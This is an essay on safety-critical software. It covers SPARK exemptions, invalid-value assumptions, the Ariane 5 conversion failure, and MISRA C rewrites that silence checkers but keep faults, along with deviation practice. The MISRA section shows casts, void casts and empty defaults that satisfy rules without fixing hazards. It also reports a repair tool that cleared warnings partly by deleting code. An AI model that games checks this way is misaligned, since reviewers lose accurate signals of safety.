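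None of the 13 needs an explicit `Off`, because code that nobody marked `On` is outside SPARK by default. The project's automatic test allows `Off` in only two named packages, but functions without any marker pass it. A programmer can therefore sometimes use this escape hatch by writing nothing. The developers openly recorded what they left out, so this is not evidence of deception, but a reader who saw only "876 of 876" would not know that a requirement for a clean result had kept difficult code out of the count.

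### Unchecked conversion and invalid values

`Ada.Unchecked_Conversion` takes the bits of a value and treats them as a value of another type, without any calculation. Programs use it to interpret data from devices and networks:

```ada
type Mode is (Idle, Filling, Draining) with Size => 8;
function To_Mode is new Ada.Unchecked_Conversion (Byte, Mode);
```

Ada normally stores the three modes as 0, 1 and 2. If the byte is 7, the result is none of the three, and is called invalid in Ada. If a SPARK procedure then uses it to index an array with one element for each mode, GNATprove does not flag the access, because it assumes the value is a real `Mode`, and every real `Mode` is a valid index. This false assumption comes from the function's return type alone, so there is no postcondition for a reviewer to question.

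In SPARK code, GNATprove checks the conversion itself. AdaCore's *Language Restrictions* gives the example of converting an `Integer` to a `Float`, where GNATprove reports that `Float` is an unsuitable target because some of its bit patterns stand for "not a number", which SPARK does not allow. GNATprove also requires both types to have the same size and the source type to have no unused bits. It makes none of these checks inside an `Off` body.

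GNATprove is more lenient with conversions to pointers. Another of AdaCore's examples converts the number 30 to a pointer. GNATprove accepts this for one kind of pointer type. It assumes that the result points to a valid object and that no other name refers to that object, and it issues warnings to confirm both assumptions by other means.

An address overlay reinterprets bits without calling a conversion function. The programmer declares a second variable at the address of the first, so that a write to one changes the other. If GNATprove can determine which object the address belongs to, it checks sizes and validity much as it does for a conversion. It cannot do this for a fixed hardware address, so by default it assumes that every value read there is valid and warns that the assumption needs review. Such warnings do not count as checks, so they do not lower the percentage of checks proved.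 A programmer can also suppress warnings about assumptions with `pragma Warnings`. The adacovex code does this for six warnings that GNATprove is assuming certain library calls do not touch global variables.

Ada has an attribute for detecting invalid data. `M'Valid` is true if the bits of `M` represent a proper value of its type. A cautious programmer might write:

```ada
if M'Valid then
   Start (M);
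else
   Stop_Pump;
end if;
```

By default, GNATprove assumes that `M'Valid` is always true and issues a warning saying so. The justification is that SPARK code cannot produce an invalid value and that the user has ensured that no other code supplies one. Entering the `else` branch would contradict this assumption, so every proof obligation in the branch holds vacuously. The compiled program can still reach that branch when the hardware sends a bad byte, and the code there may contain an overflow or a failing precondition that GNATprove did not report.

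SPARK fairly recently gained a way to specify that input data may be invalid. The 25.1 edition of AdaCore's *Language Restrictions* still stated that SPARK had none. The current guide has an aspect for this called `Potentially_Invalid`, which also appears in the GCC 16.1 manual. When a programmer marks a variable, parameter or function result with it, GNATprove stops assuming the value is valid and generally adds a validity check wherever the program evaluates it.

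AdaCore's *Specification Features* demonstrates this with a 32-bit word that a program interprets as four numbers from 0 to 127. Each number occupies eight bits, so half of its possible bit patterns are invalid. One procedure tests the data with `Valid_Scalars`, which applies `Valid` to every component, and raises an exception if the test fails. GNATprove proves that the procedure's caller is safe. Another caller reads the same data without the test, and GNATprove reports that a validity check might fail.

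Programmers have to request this treatment for each object or function, and AdaCore advises using it only where necessary because it makes proof more work. It also does not make the contracts of unanalysed functions trustworthy. In another example, an imported function returns a value of a type limited to 1 to 127, but its postcondition states that the result is invalid and equal to −1. This postcondition can introduce a contradiction into the proof, so GNATprove warns about it.

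The compiler offers only partial protection at run time. According to GCC's *Validity Checking*, Ada does not require a program to detect every read of an invalid value. By default, the program raises an exception if an invalid value would make a `case` statement jump to an arbitrary place or an assignment overwrite arbitrary memory. Developers can switch on further checks, but these often add a lot of overhead.

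### Telling a necessary boundary from an avoided proof

A reviewer can check whether SPARK's restrictions required an exclusion by switching the excluded body `On` and running GNATprove. If the body uses a feature that SPARK forbids, GNATprove stops with an error. If GNATprove accepts the language but leaves a check unproved, the restrictions did not require the exclusion, which may be hiding a hard proof or a real fault. Switching `Opening_At` to `On` would bring back the original message about the index.

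adacovex ran this experiment on its three remaining explicit exceptions. Two packages used a standard Ada container library, and GNATprove rejected it as not allowed in SPARK. The third exception was a function that read environment variables. GNATprove accepted a test version and proved its only check, so the developers put the function back into SPARK.

An error of this kind justifies excluding the forbidden operation, but not the ordinary code around it. The first of AdaCore's five levels, Stone, already asks developers to identify as much code as possible as SPARK. In the tank example, the unanalysed function could simply return the register and promise nothing. With `Raw_Level` as its new name, the rest could stay in SPARK:

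```ada
Raw : constant Integer := Raw_Level;   --  no postcondition
...
if Raw in 0 .. 4095 then
   Valve := Opening (Raw * 100 / 4095);
else
   Valve := Safe_Opening;
end if;
```

GNATprove now has to allow for any 32-bit integer, so it would report the index if the programmer forgot the test or the scaling. The test also works where `Valid` would not, because every bit pattern is a valid `Integer` and GNATprove therefore does not assume that the test succeeds.

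Other signs are visible without running the tool. At a well-documented boundary, a comment names the operation that SPARK cannot handle, the contract lists preconditions and global variables, and a test or review record covers each assumption. Some organisations, including NVIDIA, make parts of this mandatory, and a later section covers the rules in NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation*. An excluded body that contains only arithmetic and array indexing is suspicious, especially if the version history shows that someone excluded it just after GNATprove reported a problem there.

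Difficulty can be a legitimate reason to leave code unproved. Kanig and colleagues list excessive difficulty and cost among the reasons why industrial projects never verify everything formally, and the unproved code can still be tested thoroughly. But excluding a whole function body is a poor solution if only one of its checks is too hard to prove. With `pragma Annotate` on that check, GNATprove still analyses the rest of the function and lists the exception in the "Justified" column. `SPARK_Mode => Off` also removes the function's other checks, including any that would have failed after a later change.

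## Ariane 5: a conversion left unprotected by argument

An exemption can be sound when engineers approve it and become unsound years later, without anyone editing the code. This happened with the navigation software of Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher that broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The programmers worked in ordinary Ada, without SPARK's pragmas or prover. They left out the code that would have handled too large a value for a certain number, because they had argued that the number could never grow that large. The failure cost about 1.9 billion French francs, or 370 million dollars, and delayed the programme by a year, according to *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996).

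The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The Board published its findings six weeks after the accident as Lions (1996), *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*.

### From one number to the loss of the launcher

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure the launcher's orientation and movement. Their hardware and software were identical. One was active, and the other ran in parallel as a backup. The active unit sent its measurements to the on-board computer, which steered the launcher by swivelling the engine nozzles.

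Before launch, each unit aligns itself by working out from gravity and the Earth's rotation which way is down and which way is north. This calculation assumes the launcher is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off, but the software continued the calculation for about 40 seconds of flight. One result was the horizontal bias, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses.

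Lions traces the failure backwards from the explosion. In order of time, it went as follows:

1. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the backup unit converted the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. Such an integer can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767, and the bias was larger.
2. The conversion caused an "operand error", and the program had no code to handle an error at this point. The unit followed its general rule for exceptions and shut down its processor.
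3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed in the same way. The on-board computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data. The on-board computer interpreted them as flight data and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The launcher turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

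The alignment function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

The evidence for this account is strong. Searchers recovered both units near the launch site, investigators read the failure data from the units' memory, and simulations using the actual trajectory reproduced the whole chain of events.

### Seven variables at risk, four protected

The project had set a maximum load of 80% for the unit's processor, and every added test uses processor time. To decide where tests were needed, the engineers analysed every operation that could raise an exception. They found seven variables that could cause an operand error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, reasoning that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

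palm123 (2020), in *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management*, an article on a French community site, prints a scan of what it presents as the code. Simplified and with English names, the treatment of two of the variables looks like this:

```ada
--  Vertical bias: protected
Wide := Integer_32 (Scale_V * Vertical_Bias);
if Wide > 32_767 then
   Stored_V := 32_767;
elsif Wide < -32_768 then
   Stored_V := -32_768;
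else
   Stored_V := Integer_16 (Wide);
end if;

--  Horizontal bias: not protected
Stored_H := Integer_16 (Scale_H * Horizontal_Bias);
```

The listing fits the Board's description, but its origin is uncertain. In a newsgroup post, KK6GM quotes another contributor who dismissed source code then in circulation as a fabrication because it contained syntax errors. It is unclear whether that was the same code.

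If the listing is genuine, the protection was a clamp like the one on the glider's latitude. Its first line still fails if the value does not fit into 32 bits, although that range is about 65,000 times as large as the range of 16 bits. The last line is an ordinary numeric conversion, unlike the unchecked conversions described earlier, so a value that does not fit causes an error instead of silently becoming a different number. "Unprotected" means that nobody had written code to handle that error. The error apparently came from the processor's floating-point hardware, as KK6GM explains.

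Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Board, gives a different account in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020). He recalls that the programmers first wrote a guard against such values and then removed it to reduce the processor's load. According to the Board's report, engineers added protection to four variables after the analysis. The report is probably more reliable on this point than an interview 24 years later, but in both versions the engineers deliberately left the conversion unprotected.

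Partners at several contractual levels agreed to that choice. But the Board found no direct reference to a justification in the source code, and concluded that the volume of project documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. A MISRA deviation needs both approval and a record. The Ariane engineers had the approval, but a reviewer could not have learned from the code that anyone had made this decision.

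### True for Ariane 4, unchecked for Ariane 5

The unit's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, the previous launcher. In *Put it in the contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) argue that the engineers' analysis was right for Ariane 4 and that the mistake was reusing its result for Ariane 5. They consider it legitimate to omit a check for a condition that has been proved impossible.

The Board's findings support the first half of this. During the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, the horizontal bias cannot reach the limit, and no such failure had occurred. But "proved" is too strong, because the Board saw no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and it found that the engineers had not fully understood what values the horizontal bias could take once the launcher was moving.

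Horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4. The report does not give values for the bias, but an invented figure shows how a large margin can disappear. Suppose the stored number peaked at 8,000 on Ariane 4, about a quarter of the limit. If it grows in proportion to velocity, it would rise toward 40,000 on Ariane 5, and the conversion would fail when it exceeded the limit.

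The calculation had no purpose in flight on either launcher. It continued after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. If an Ariane 4 countdown stopped in its last seconds, the still-running alignment allowed a restart without a new alignment, which would take 45 minutes or more. Ariane launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 has a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked. In *Logiciels : comment chasser les bugs ?*, the computer scientist Berry (1996) points out that this is odd given the 80% limit. If the engineers left a conversion unprotected to save processor time, they could have saved more by removing the useless code around it.

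Several later steps could have exposed the problem. The partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier did not test the unit against it. The project had also planned to include the real units in simulations of complete flights, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because the test signals would not be precise enough. The Board accepted the project's technical reasons as valid but thought it risky to assume that separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had already validated the units. A ground test with simulated accelerometer signals and a turntable would have revealed the failure.

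*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) uses the Ariane case to show that a record of success counts as evidence for a new use only if the new setting is similar enough to the old one. It reports that Ariane 4 eventually made 113 successful launches and had three failures. Every Ariane 4 launch followed a trajectory on which the bias stayed small, so none of them tested what would happen if it became large.

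Comparing the two versions of the software would not have helped either, because the code was practically the same and the relevant difference was in the rocket.

### The same decision as a SPARK assumption

In SPARK, the conversion would have created a proof obligation. *The Ariane 5 explosion*, an analysis by a software engineer, gives the required precondition: the value must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. GNATprove could not have established this from the program alone, because the limit depends on how the launcher flies. It would have reported that the check might fail, and an engineer convinced by the Ariane 4 argument could have answered with `pragma Assume`:

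```ada
Scaled := Scale_H * Horizontal_Bias;
pragma Assume (Scaled in -32_768.0 .. 32_767.0,
               "limited by the launcher's trajectory");
Stored_H := Integer_16 (Scaled);
```

GNATprove would then have reported the conversion as proved for Ariane 5 as well, because neither the code nor the assumption specifies the rocket. Its search for contradictions would not have caught the error either. *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018) concludes more generally that verification could have found the fault only if the specification had included the new range of values.

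The pragma would still have been an improvement. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) criticises the Ariane 4 code for providing no way to store, inspect or validate its assumption. With the pragma, an engineer preparing the software for Ariane 5 could have searched for `Assume`, found the word "trajectory", and asked whether the statement was still true.

Ariane 5 differed from a SPARK program compiled without run-time checks in how it failed. The SPARK program would have continued with a wrong value, whereas the hardware on Ariane 5 detected the error at once. The launcher was lost because of the response that the specification required. For any exception, the unit had to report the failure, store its circumstances in memory and shut down its processor. It could not restart in flight, because the launcher's orientation is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown.

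This rule rested on the view that exceptions come from random hardware faults, which a backup unit can handle. Berry calls it a law of the space industry that a detected failure is not serious. That is reasonable for mechanical parts, which rarely break at the same moment, but two copies of the same program given the same input will fail together.

The argument about the bias may even have justified the shutdown. In an online discussion among programmers, Eachus states that engineers had closed the question of this conversion with a proof that an overflow would indicate a hardware fault. The claim is second-hand, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. The engineers believed that

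*an Ariane 4 trajectory and working hardware imply that the bias fits into 16 bits.*

If the bias does not fit, the trajectory is not the one assumed, the hardware is broken, or both. On Ariane 4 the trajectory is known to match the assumption, so the hardware must be broken, and shutting down the unit is the right response. On Ariane 5 the trajectory did not match, and the rule shut down two healthy units. Anyone who rechecks an old assumption therefore also has to recheck the error handling that relies on it.

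Clamping the number would probably have saved the launcher. The number had no use after lift-off, so a wrong value would have done no harm, unlike a wrong latitude on the glider.

### Whether a written contract would have prevented it

Jézéquel and Meyer call the failure a "reuse specification error". They write that the limit on the horizontal bias appeared in an obscure part of a document but nowhere in the code. They argue that a precondition on the conversion routine would probably have prevented the loss, because any competent quality team would have checked every call against it. They recommend writing such preconditions in Eiffel, a programming language Meyer designed.

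Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replies that the programmers would have had to write down a condition they thought could not be violated, and to write it correctly. Jézéquel and Meyer's proposed precondition shows how hard it is to write one correctly. It takes an integer as input, although the failure occurred while converting a floating-point number *to* an integer, and it accepts negative values of any size. The reviewers would also have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the partners had deliberately left out of the supplier's specification.

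A prover would address the first of these objections, because GNATprove reports an unproved conversion whether or not the programmer thinks overflow is likely, and somebody then has to deal with it explicitly. A language that forces programmers to handle every exception would have a similar effect, according to a University of Bielefeld overview, *The Ariane 5 Failure*. In such a language, a programmer would have had to write a handler that does nothing to reproduce the fault, and a safety review could require someone to inspect all such handlers.

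Garlington's objection about the missing trajectory is harder to answer. An explicit assumption helps only if someone reads it who knows enough about the new rocket to see that it is false. Le Lann goes further and denies that the software was at fault. He argues that the project failed to capture the requirements of the whole system, and that a proper method would have listed horizontal velocity as an external quantity whose range had to be fixed before anyone wrote code. The Board blamed specification and design errors in the software, but its findings about the missing trajectory support much of his case.

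### The Board's recommendations

The Board made 14 recommendations, which ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* reproduces. In those concerning this failure and the response to it, the Board said the project should switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, never allow a sensor to stop sending its best available data, and confine exceptions to the task in which they occur wherever feasible.

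Others concern the argument that had left the conversion unprotected:

- Identify every implicit assumption that the code and its justification documents make about the values supplied by equipment, and check these assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use.
- Verify the range of every internal and communication variable in the software.
- Give justification documents the same attention as code, and find better ways to keep the two consistent.
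- Include people from outside the project in reviews, and have reviewers judge the substance of arguments instead of checking that someone has carried out a verification.
- Put trajectory data into specifications and test requirements.

In the body of the report, the Board adds that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of the limits that result from how it was built. For the inertial unit, the declaration would have stated the largest horizontal bias it could process. An engineer could then have compared that limit with the bias expected from the trajectory data before the flight. The supplier knew the limit and the launcher's designers could have worked out the expected bias, but the specification that passed between them contained neither figure.

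## MISRA C: rewrites that satisfy the rule and keep the fault

The conversion on Ariane 5 caused an error because the hardware detected a value that did not fit. In C, converting an unsigned integer to a smaller unsigned type never causes an error. If the value does not fit, the program keeps only the low-order bits and continues with a wrong number. MISRA C has a rule against such conversions, but a programmer can rewrite the line until the checker stops reporting it and still get the wrong number.

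Andrew Banks, the MISRA C chairman, thinks this attitude is common. In training slides from July 2025, he lists programmers who want to keep the checker "happy" among the typical users of analysis tools, and suggests that they may rely on the tool without reading the guidelines (Banks, 2025, in *MISRA*). The guideline numbers and categories below come from SciTools' *MISRA C 2025*, a list of the guidelines that one commercial checker covers.

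### A cast that still truncates

```c
uint32_t pulses = count_pulses();
uint16_t stored;

stored = pulses;                /* before: violates Rule 10.3 */
stored = (uint16_t) pulses;     /* after: no message */
```

Rule 10.3 forbids assigning a value to a variable of a narrower type. The cast satisfies the rule because its result already has 16 bits. If `pulses` is 70,000, it exceeds the 16-bit maximum of 65,535, so C subtracts 65,536 and stores 4,464, with or without the cast. A compiler will normally produce the same instructions for both lines.

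The cast shows that the programmer knew about the narrowing, but not that anyone checked the range. Rule 10.5 restricts casting a value to an unsuitable kind of type, such as a number to an enumeration, but it allows this cast.

MISRA addresses the remaining hazard through directives. Its rules depend only on the source code, but its directives also involve design documents, requirements or judgement, so tools can at best help to check them. Directive 4.1 requires developers to minimise run-time failures, and Directive 4.14 requires them to check values from outside the program. A proper repair tests whether `pulses` exceeds 65,535 before the cast and treats a larger count as a fault. Clamping the count to 65,535 would hide the fault, as it did with the glider's latitude.

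### A discarded error code

```c
write_setting(MAX_PRESSURE, 40U);           /* before: violates Rule 17.7 */
(void) write_setting(MAX_PRESSURE, 40U);    /* after: no message */
```

Rule 17.7 requires a program to use the value a function returns. Checkers accept a cast to `void` as a use, because it shows that the programmer discarded the value on purpose. If `write_setting` returns an error code because the memory is worn out, the program ignores it with or without the cast, and the device keeps using the old pressure limit.

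Directive 4.7 requires a program to test any error information a function returns, so casting the return value to `void` does not satisfy it. SciTools' checker supports the directive, but any tool must first identify which return values are error codes.

Sometimes a program has no useful response to an error. Stabellini (2022) proposed a patch for Xen, an open-source hypervisor, which is software that runs several operating systems on one machine. A reviewer of the patch wrote that when Xen's developers ignore a result on purpose, they cast it to `void` and add a comment. The reviewer called this "technically not-compliant" and wanted the project to document that it allows such deviations if they carry a comment. The comment at least lets a colleague judge the reason for ignoring the error.

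### A variable set to zero

```c
uint16_t level;           /* before: violates Rule 9.1 */
uint16_t level = 0U;      /* after: no message */

if (sensor_ready()) {
    level = read_level();
}
set_inlet(level);         /* opens wider the emptier the tank is */
```

Rule 9.1 forbids reading a local variable before the program has given it a value. In the first version, `set_inlet` typically receives whatever was left in memory if the sensor is not ready. The second version passes 0, which means an empty tank, so the inlet opens fully even if the tank is about to overflow. This behaviour is at least repeatable, and a test with the sensor disconnected could reveal it. But the checker no longer reports the fault, and it will not report a later change that adds another path on which the program never reads the sensor.

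Rule 9.1 is mandatory, so the programmer cannot ask for a deviation and has to change the code. A better change would call `set_inlet` only after a successful reading and close the inlet otherwise. No other rule reliably catches the bad version. Rule 2.2, which forbids dead code, could at most apply to a zero that the program never uses, and that zero would be harmless.

### An empty default branch

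```c
switch (mode) {
    case IDLE:      stop_pump();      break;
    case FILLING:   open_inlet();     break;
    case DRAINING:  open_outlet();    break;
    default:        /* no action */   break;    /* added for Rule 16.4 */
}
```

Rule 16.4 requires every `switch` statement to have a `default` label, so that the programmer considers unexpected values. A `default` that contains only a comment and a `break` satisfies the rule without changing what the program does. If a corrupted message sets a pump controller's `mode` to 7, the `switch` still does nothing, and the pump keeps running if it was already running. Rule 15.7 similarly requires a chain of `else if` branches to end with an `else`, which can also contain only a comment. If the mode comes from outside the program, Directive 4.14 requires a validity check, which neither empty branch provides.

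The edit can also make the code less safe. The GCC compiler can warn when a `switch` on an enumeration has no case for one of its values, but it omits the warning if there is a `default`. If a colleague later adds a fourth mode, `CLEANING`, and forgets to update this `switch`, the empty `default` prevents the compiler from reporting the omission, and the `switch` silently does nothing in the new mode.

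### A pointer conversion in disguise

A program receives a message as separate bytes and wants to read four of them as one number:

```c
uint8_t  msg[8];
uint32_t speed;

/* Before: violates Rule 11.3 */
speed = *(uint32_t *) &msg[1];

/* After: the same access through a union */
union { uint8_t *bytes; uint32_t *word; } u;
u.bytes = &msg[1];
speed = *u.word;
```

Rule 11.3 forbids converting a pointer to one type of object into a pointer to another type. Some processors can read a 32-bit number only from an address divisible by four, and `&msg[1]` may not be divisible by four. Reading bytes through a pointer of the wrong type is also undefined under the C standard. The union stores both pointers in the same memory, so the second version makes the same access without the conversion that Rule 11.3 forbids.

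Until 2025, the main obstacle to this trick was Rule 19.2, which only advises against unions. MISRA C:2025 added Rule 19.3 (LDRA, *MISRA C 2025*, 2025), a required rule that forbids reading a union member the program has not set. The example sets `bytes` and reads `word`, so it now violates Rule 19.3.

A programmer can also hide the conversion in a function:

```c
static uint32_t read_word(const void *p)
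{
    const uint32_t *word = p;    /* Rule 11.5, advisory */
    return *word;
}
```

MISRA permits passing `&msg[1]` to a wrapper function as a `void` pointer, which can point to data of any type. Converting it back to a typed pointer inside the wrapper violates Rule 11.5, but that rule is only advisory. The wrapper therefore replaces a violation that needs a deviation with one that does not. If the program calls the wrapper in 50 places, the checker reports one line instead of 50.

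Copying the four bytes into `speed` with `memcpy` removes the alignment problem and the undefined access, but it violates Rule 21.15, a required rule under which both arguments must point to compatible types. A compliant repair builds the number from the individual bytes with shifts. Unlike the other versions, this also makes the byte order explicit.

Except in the pointer example, the guidelines most likely to catch these rewrites are directives. SciTools' checker does not cover Directive 4.1, so a programmer or model that works only from the tool's messages may miss the remaining hazard.

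### Deviations as the official alternative

When a rule does not suit the code, MISRA tells developers to leave the code as it is and record a deviation. *MISRA Compliance:2020* sets out the process, which MISRA made mandatory for MISRA C:2012 from its second amendment onwards.

A deviation record names the guideline, describes when the violation is acceptable, gives the reason and the technical background, and lists any precautions. It must also let reviewers find every place where it applies, and a designated technical authority must approve it. The accepted reasons are code quality, access to hardware and the use of existing code. MISRA adds that a gain in quality must not reduce safety or security. Existing code can justify a deviation if its developers never intended it to comply, or if two pieces of code comply separately but violate a guideline when combined.

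Even with one of these reasons, developers are not allowed to deviate if a reasonable alternative would avoid the violation. They also have to consider the effect on other guidelines, because one guideline may protect the program only if the program also follows another.

MISRA's sample record concerns engine software that multiplies two 16-bit numbers:

```c
prod = (uint32_t) qty * (uint32_t) time_step;    /* compliant */
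prod = qty * time_step;                          /* deviation from Rule 10.6 */
```

The project's compiler translates the compliant line into a call to a library routine that takes up to 100 clock cycles, and the other line into a single-cycle instruction. According to the record, the slow version would break the program's timing requirements and put the vehicle's emissions target at risk. The record gives reasons for rejecting a faster clock, another processor, another compiler and a rewritten library routine. It concludes that the two lines are functionally identical and that the deviation has no consequences.

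That conclusion is wrong. On this compiler, C converts both 16-bit operands to *signed* 32-bit integers before multiplying them. If both are 50,000, the product is 2.5 billion, which fits in an unsigned 32-bit integer but exceeds the signed maximum of about 2.147 billion. Signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C. The compliant line does not have this overflow, which appears to be the one AdaCore criticised.

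The example is therefore a weak argument for deviations, but it also shows their main advantage over a contorted rewrite. The record contains an explicit claim that the two versions are equivalent, and its tags identify ten places in the code. A reader who knows C's conversion rules can refute the claim and find every affected line. The cast in `(uint16_t) pulses` gives a reader no claim to test and no reason to look. A deviation also leaves the original code intact, so the hazard is no harder to see than before.

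Many deviations repeat a familiar pattern, so a project can approve a *deviation permit* in advance that describes the pattern and the conditions for using it. *MISRA C:2012 permits* (Ward, 2021) announced a public set of permits, including ones for hardware access and automatically generated code. Permits save effort but can spread a mistake. MISRA's sample permit for the multiplication specifies the number and width of the operands but not their range, so every project that copied it would allow the same overflow.

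At the start of a project, customer and supplier can also re-categorise guidelines. They may make a required guideline mandatory but may not relax it. They may tighten an advisory guideline or *disapply* it, which means nobody checks it. MISRA recommends making many required guidelines mandatory to keep the number of violations down. The drawback is that a programmer with a good reason to deviate must then rewrite the code to comply.

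MISRA calls code from outside the project "adopted code". This includes device drivers, libraries, older software and the output of modelling tools. Adopted code gets its own plan, which may be less strict because developers often cannot change the code, but somebody still has to review each violation. MISRA says compliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for adopted code to be of good quality.

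### The Xen hypervisor's public list

Companies rarely publish their deviation records, but Xen does. A patch by the Xen Project (2023) created a list of deviations from MISRA C:2012, to supplement those that developers mark with comments in the code. The project's policy, in Xen Project's *MISRA C rules for Xen*, is that breaking a rule is sometimes best because compliance is impossible or another solution gives better code. The same document acknowledges that the existing code does not fully comply. These are some of the entries in Xen Project's *MISRA C deviations for Xen*:

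| Rule | What Xen permits | Scope | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Dead code | Whole project | Nobody can prove compliance in general; reviews and timing tests give enough confidence |
| 9.5 | Leaving out the array size in certain initialisers | Whole project | Programmers are more likely to make a mistake when they state the size |
| 11.8 | Removing `const` from a pointer | One copying function, among others | The function does not modify the data; a fix would make the code more complex and less readable |
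| 13.5 | Side effects to the right of `&&` and `\|\|` | Whole project | All developers and reviewers know how these operators work |
| 16.4 | No `default` label | `switch` on an enumeration | The compiler stops the build if a case is missing |
| 17.7 | Ignoring a returned value | Four functions | The value only repeats one of the arguments |

Xen's entry for Rule 16.4 addresses the empty `default`. Xen's developers build with a compiler option that turns the warning about a missing case into an error, so a `switch` that omits a new enumeration value does not compile. An empty `default` would suppress that warning, so for this hazard, omitting `default` as a documented violation is safer than adding an empty one to comply. The compiler check does not help if the variable holds a value outside the enumeration, which a `default` that handles the error would catch.

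Xen exempts functions such as `__builtin_memcpy` from Rule 17.7 because their return values contain no new information. The checker still reports an ignored error code from any other function. If developers instead wrote `(void)` before every harmless call, they could easily start doing the same for calls that can fail.

Xen is similarly careful with Rule 16.3, which requires each branch of a `switch` to end with `break`. It also accepts a branch that ends with `BUG()`, its call for fatal failures, but not one that ends with `ASSERT_UNREACHABLE()`, because that check works only in debug builds.

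The entry for Rule 13.5 is much weaker. In `ready() && start()`, C calls `start` only if `ready` returned true, and the rule exists because people overlook this. Xen's justification is that its developers know how the operator works. But developers who know this can still overlook it, and if they leave, the assumption can become false without any change to the code. Xen's entry for Rule 14.2, which restricts `for` loops, gives a more debatable but more substantial reason, that the severe restrictions outweigh any benefit to reviewers.

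The entries for Rules 2.2, 13.5 and 14.2 also note that Xen's checker, ECLAIR, treats these rules as disapplied. All three are required rules, which MISRA does not allow a project to disapply. MISRA also considers it essential that reviewers can identify every violation. A project-wide deviation has much the same effect as disapplying the rule, but the reason is public, so an outsider can see that one of these exemptions is justified by what developers know and another by reviews and tests.

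### Faults introduced by compliance edits

Leaving working code alone also avoids the risk of breaking it. MISRA warns that a project that checks for compliance late will have to redo a great deal of coding, review and testing, and can easily introduce defects in the process. It accepts that for code with a proven record, this risk may outweigh the benefit of compliance. Two studies give some idea of the size of this risk, although neither directly measured the effects of editing C code to satisfy MISRA.

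Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, examined about 91,000 lines of C in driver software from the chip maker NXP for a device that receives television on mobile phones. NXP's developers had not followed a coding standard, so the violations had stayed in the code. The researchers ran a MISRA C:2004 checker on 214 versions from August 2006 to June 2007 and tracked each violation across versions. If a bug fix changed or deleted the line containing a violation, they counted the violation as pointing to a fault.

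They found violations of 72 rules. Only nine rules located faulty lines significantly better than picking lines at random, and for 29 rules no violation was on a line that a bug fix touched. Boogerd and Moonen compared these rates with an earlier finding by Adams that a correction introduces a new fault with a probability of 0.15. If a proportion *p* of a rule's violations are real faults, and each edit introduces a fault with probability *q*, then editing *n* violations changes the number of faults by about

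*n* × (*q* − *p*).

Rule 10.1 of MISRA C:2004, which restricts implicit integer conversions, had 516 violations, and fixing one had an 11% chance of removing a fault. If each edit also had a 15% chance of introducing a fault, which is Adams's rate, fixing them all would remove about 57 faults and introduce about 77. At that rate, 61 of the 72 rules had too low a chance of removing faults to justify the edits. Boogerd and Moonen conclude that full compliance might have made this software less reliable.

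The conclusion depends heavily on *q*, which Adams measured for bug fixes in other software. Adding a cast is probably less risky than fixing a bug, but the formula assumes that each edit to a faulty line removes the fault, and adding a cast does not. The study also covered only one project, and its method misses faults that nobody had found by the end. The study's advice to choose the rules that find faults in the project at hand does not require an exact value for *q*.

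A more recent experiment measured the side effects of edits directly, but on Java code and with an automatic tool. Liyanage, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *On the need to perform comprehensive evaluations of automated program repair benchmarks*, ran the repair tool Sorald on 2,393 files from the programming site Stack Overflow. Sorald applies fixed recipes to clear warnings from the checker SonarQube. It removed 3,423 of 3,529 violations (97%), but of 8,212 generated tests that had passed on the original code, 1,962 failed after the repairs.

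The 24% failure rate overstates the damage. In 1,694 cases, a test failed because it could not access code that Sorald had made private, usually by adding a private constructor to stop other code from creating objects of a class. This is the rule's purpose when a class contains only utility functions. Another 189 tests failed because 61 files no longer compiled, which a developer would notice at once.

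Another 78 tests, just under 1% of the total, failed because the program behaved differently, and the repairs behind these failures are closer to the rewrites in this section. Some of Sorald's changes to arithmetic produced wrong results. In 59 of the 78 cases, the test expected an exception that the repaired code no longer raised. The tests recorded whatever the original code did, so a few of these changes may have been improvements. But Liyanage and colleagues report that one of the main causes was that Sorald had deleted the code. This removed the violations too, so a measure that counts only cleared warnings would record the deletions as successful repairs.

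### Generated code and code written by AI

MISRA has long treated the output of code generators more leniently than handwritten code. MISRA (2025) defines a code generator as a tool that translates a model, such as a diagram of a control system, into source code, much as a compiler translates source code into machine code. Banks lists a re-categorisation plan for such code, which MISRA has published for both the 2023 and 2025 editions and which relaxes some advisory guidelines. This is reasonable if people maintain the model and never edit the generated code, and if the generator produces the same output each time, so that engineers can test it thoroughly once.

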